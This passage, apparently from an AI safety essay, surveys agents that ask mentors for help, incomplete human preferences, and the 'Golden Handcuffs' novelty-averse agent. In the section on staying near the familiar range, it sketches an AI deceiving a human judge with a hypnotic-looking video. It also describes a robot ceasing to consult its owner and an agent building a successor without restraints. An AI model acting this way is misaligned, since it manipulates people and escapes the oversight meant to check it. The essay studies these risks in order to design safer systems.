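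Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen before, and the mentor shows what they would do. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably the more the situations differ. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's total regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the time $T$. Its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks therefore both approach zero.

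The guarantee is weak when situations have many features. If there are $n$ of them, the bound on total regret grows with

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

so halving the bound on average regret takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as long. That is 16 times as long with one feature and about four million times as long with ten. Like the guarantees for gradual domain adaptation, this one also assumes that small changes never make a large difference.

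Catastrophe can be likely overall even when its average chance per step is small. If each of $T$ steps carries a $1/T$ chance of catastrophe, the average chance goes to zero as $T$ grows, but the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at about 63 per cent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee, that the total chance goes to zero, for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe.

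All these results guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, which is reassuring only if the mentor knows what to do.

### Questions people can't answer well

Mara can read the question "Would you like a drink with 2,000 milligrams of caffeine?" without understanding it if she doesn't know that her usual coffee has 90 milligrams. A system could explain this, but its explanation might also influence her answer.

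Even deciding when to ask requires some knowledge of what people care about. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, an essay about Armstrong's approach, gives the example of a machine deciding whether to ask permission before moving six centimetres to the right. Asking is usually pointless, but it is vital if there is a cat between the machine and the wall. The essay also considers Rohin Shah's suggestion that when people's answers would depend on the wording, the system should ask them how they want to be asked. It objects that all this would be much easier for a system that already knew people's extrapolated preferences, and that a system without that knowledge might not manage it.

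A commenter replied that Alice can help Bob without knowing his extrapolated preferences, as long as she wants to help him. She could probably even help an alien, making some mistakes but no catastrophic ones, if she first learned how it thought and was very careful while learning. This seems right for most help, but it is less convincing when Bob's answer changes with the wording of the question, because Alice can want to help him and still not know which wording to use.

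People with no settled answer create a further problem, because they can make a system less willing to ask. Suppose a robot thinks a certain action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to its owner, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 1 on average. If the owner always answers correctly, asking is worth $\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(0) = 2$. If she answers wrongly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, it is worth

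$$\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)(4) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,(-2) = 2 - 3\varepsilon,$$

so the robot does better by not asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds one third.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational. She may pick at random, and so reverse her choice when the question is repeated. A robot that treats these reversals as errors could stop waiting for her answers, even on matters where she has clear preferences. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that systems should allow for incomplete preferences. In practice, a person should be able to answer that she can't compare the options. The system should then stop pressing her, but her answer doesn't determine what it should do.

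### Staying near the familiar range

When nobody can answer, a system can avoid the novel outcome. One argument for doing so is that people's dislike of extreme outcomes is itself a preference the system should respect. Scott Alexander recoiled from the extremes of every moral theory he considered. Someone with this reaction may want a machine to avoid outcomes where her judgements stop making sense, and not to rely on whatever she would say about them, rather than work out which extreme she would approve of.

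Giving every candidate goal some weight doesn't reliably prevent extreme outcomes. Suppose the candidate goals are satisfaction and enjoyment, which must add up to 12 in any life. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a life with a satisfaction of 12 and no enjoyment scores 6.6, while an even split scores 6. Choosing the life in which the lower of the two values is highest does give the even split.

It is also hard to say what counts as near. $R$ is better than any life Mara knows, yet it resembles them much more than $P$ does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that a system should do only what people would recognise as acceptable, and do nothing if a plan seems too strange. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* objects that a plan can look ordinary when it isn't. A machine might make a normal-looking video whose colours hypnotise the one person it has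 to persuade. A reply in the comments distinguishes between plans that look acceptable to a human judge and plans that are acceptable as the machine understands them. A machine that checked plans against its own understanding would reject the video, because it would know why the colours were there. But developers would first have to give it the right concept of "acceptable".

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that avoids novelty without needing such a concept. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its expected reward is at most

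$$(1-p)(1) + p(-L) = 1 - (L+1)p.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below, which must happen by the time $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. If $L$ is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance is enough for the mentor to take over.

The agent starts with some belief in every environment that a computer program could generate. For anything that has never happened before, some of those programs predict disaster as soon as it does, and they carry more weight if the event is simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting on its own, will never be the first to cause an event $E$ if

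$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the $L$ required. The agent still does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and it hands over control less and less often.

No computer can run this agent exactly, and the proof assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint. Its main drawback is that it can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If curing a disease required a simple, recognisable step that no mentor had ever taken, the agent would not take it. A similar rule for doctors in 1977 would have prevented the first IVF birth and all later ones.

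A system that never leaves the familiar range can miss outcomes that are better under every remaining extrapolation. Suppose the familiar range ends at 10 and the two candidate utility functions are $u(x) = x$ and $v(x) = x - x^2/40$. Moving from 10 to 60 would gain 50 if $u$ is right and lose 37.5 if $v$ is right, so there is a case for refusing. But moving from 10 to 20 would gain 10 under $u$ and 2.5 under $v$. A system that maximizes the worst score across the two functions would choose exactly 20. It does so only because both functions are reasonable, since adding a third function more pessimistic than $v$ could keep it at 10.

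Sometimes no familiar option is available. If a new disease is spreading, doing nothing may lead to an outcome as unprecedented as that of any treatment. Society can make some novel outcomes familiar by moving toward them gradually, but an epidemic spreads too fast for that.
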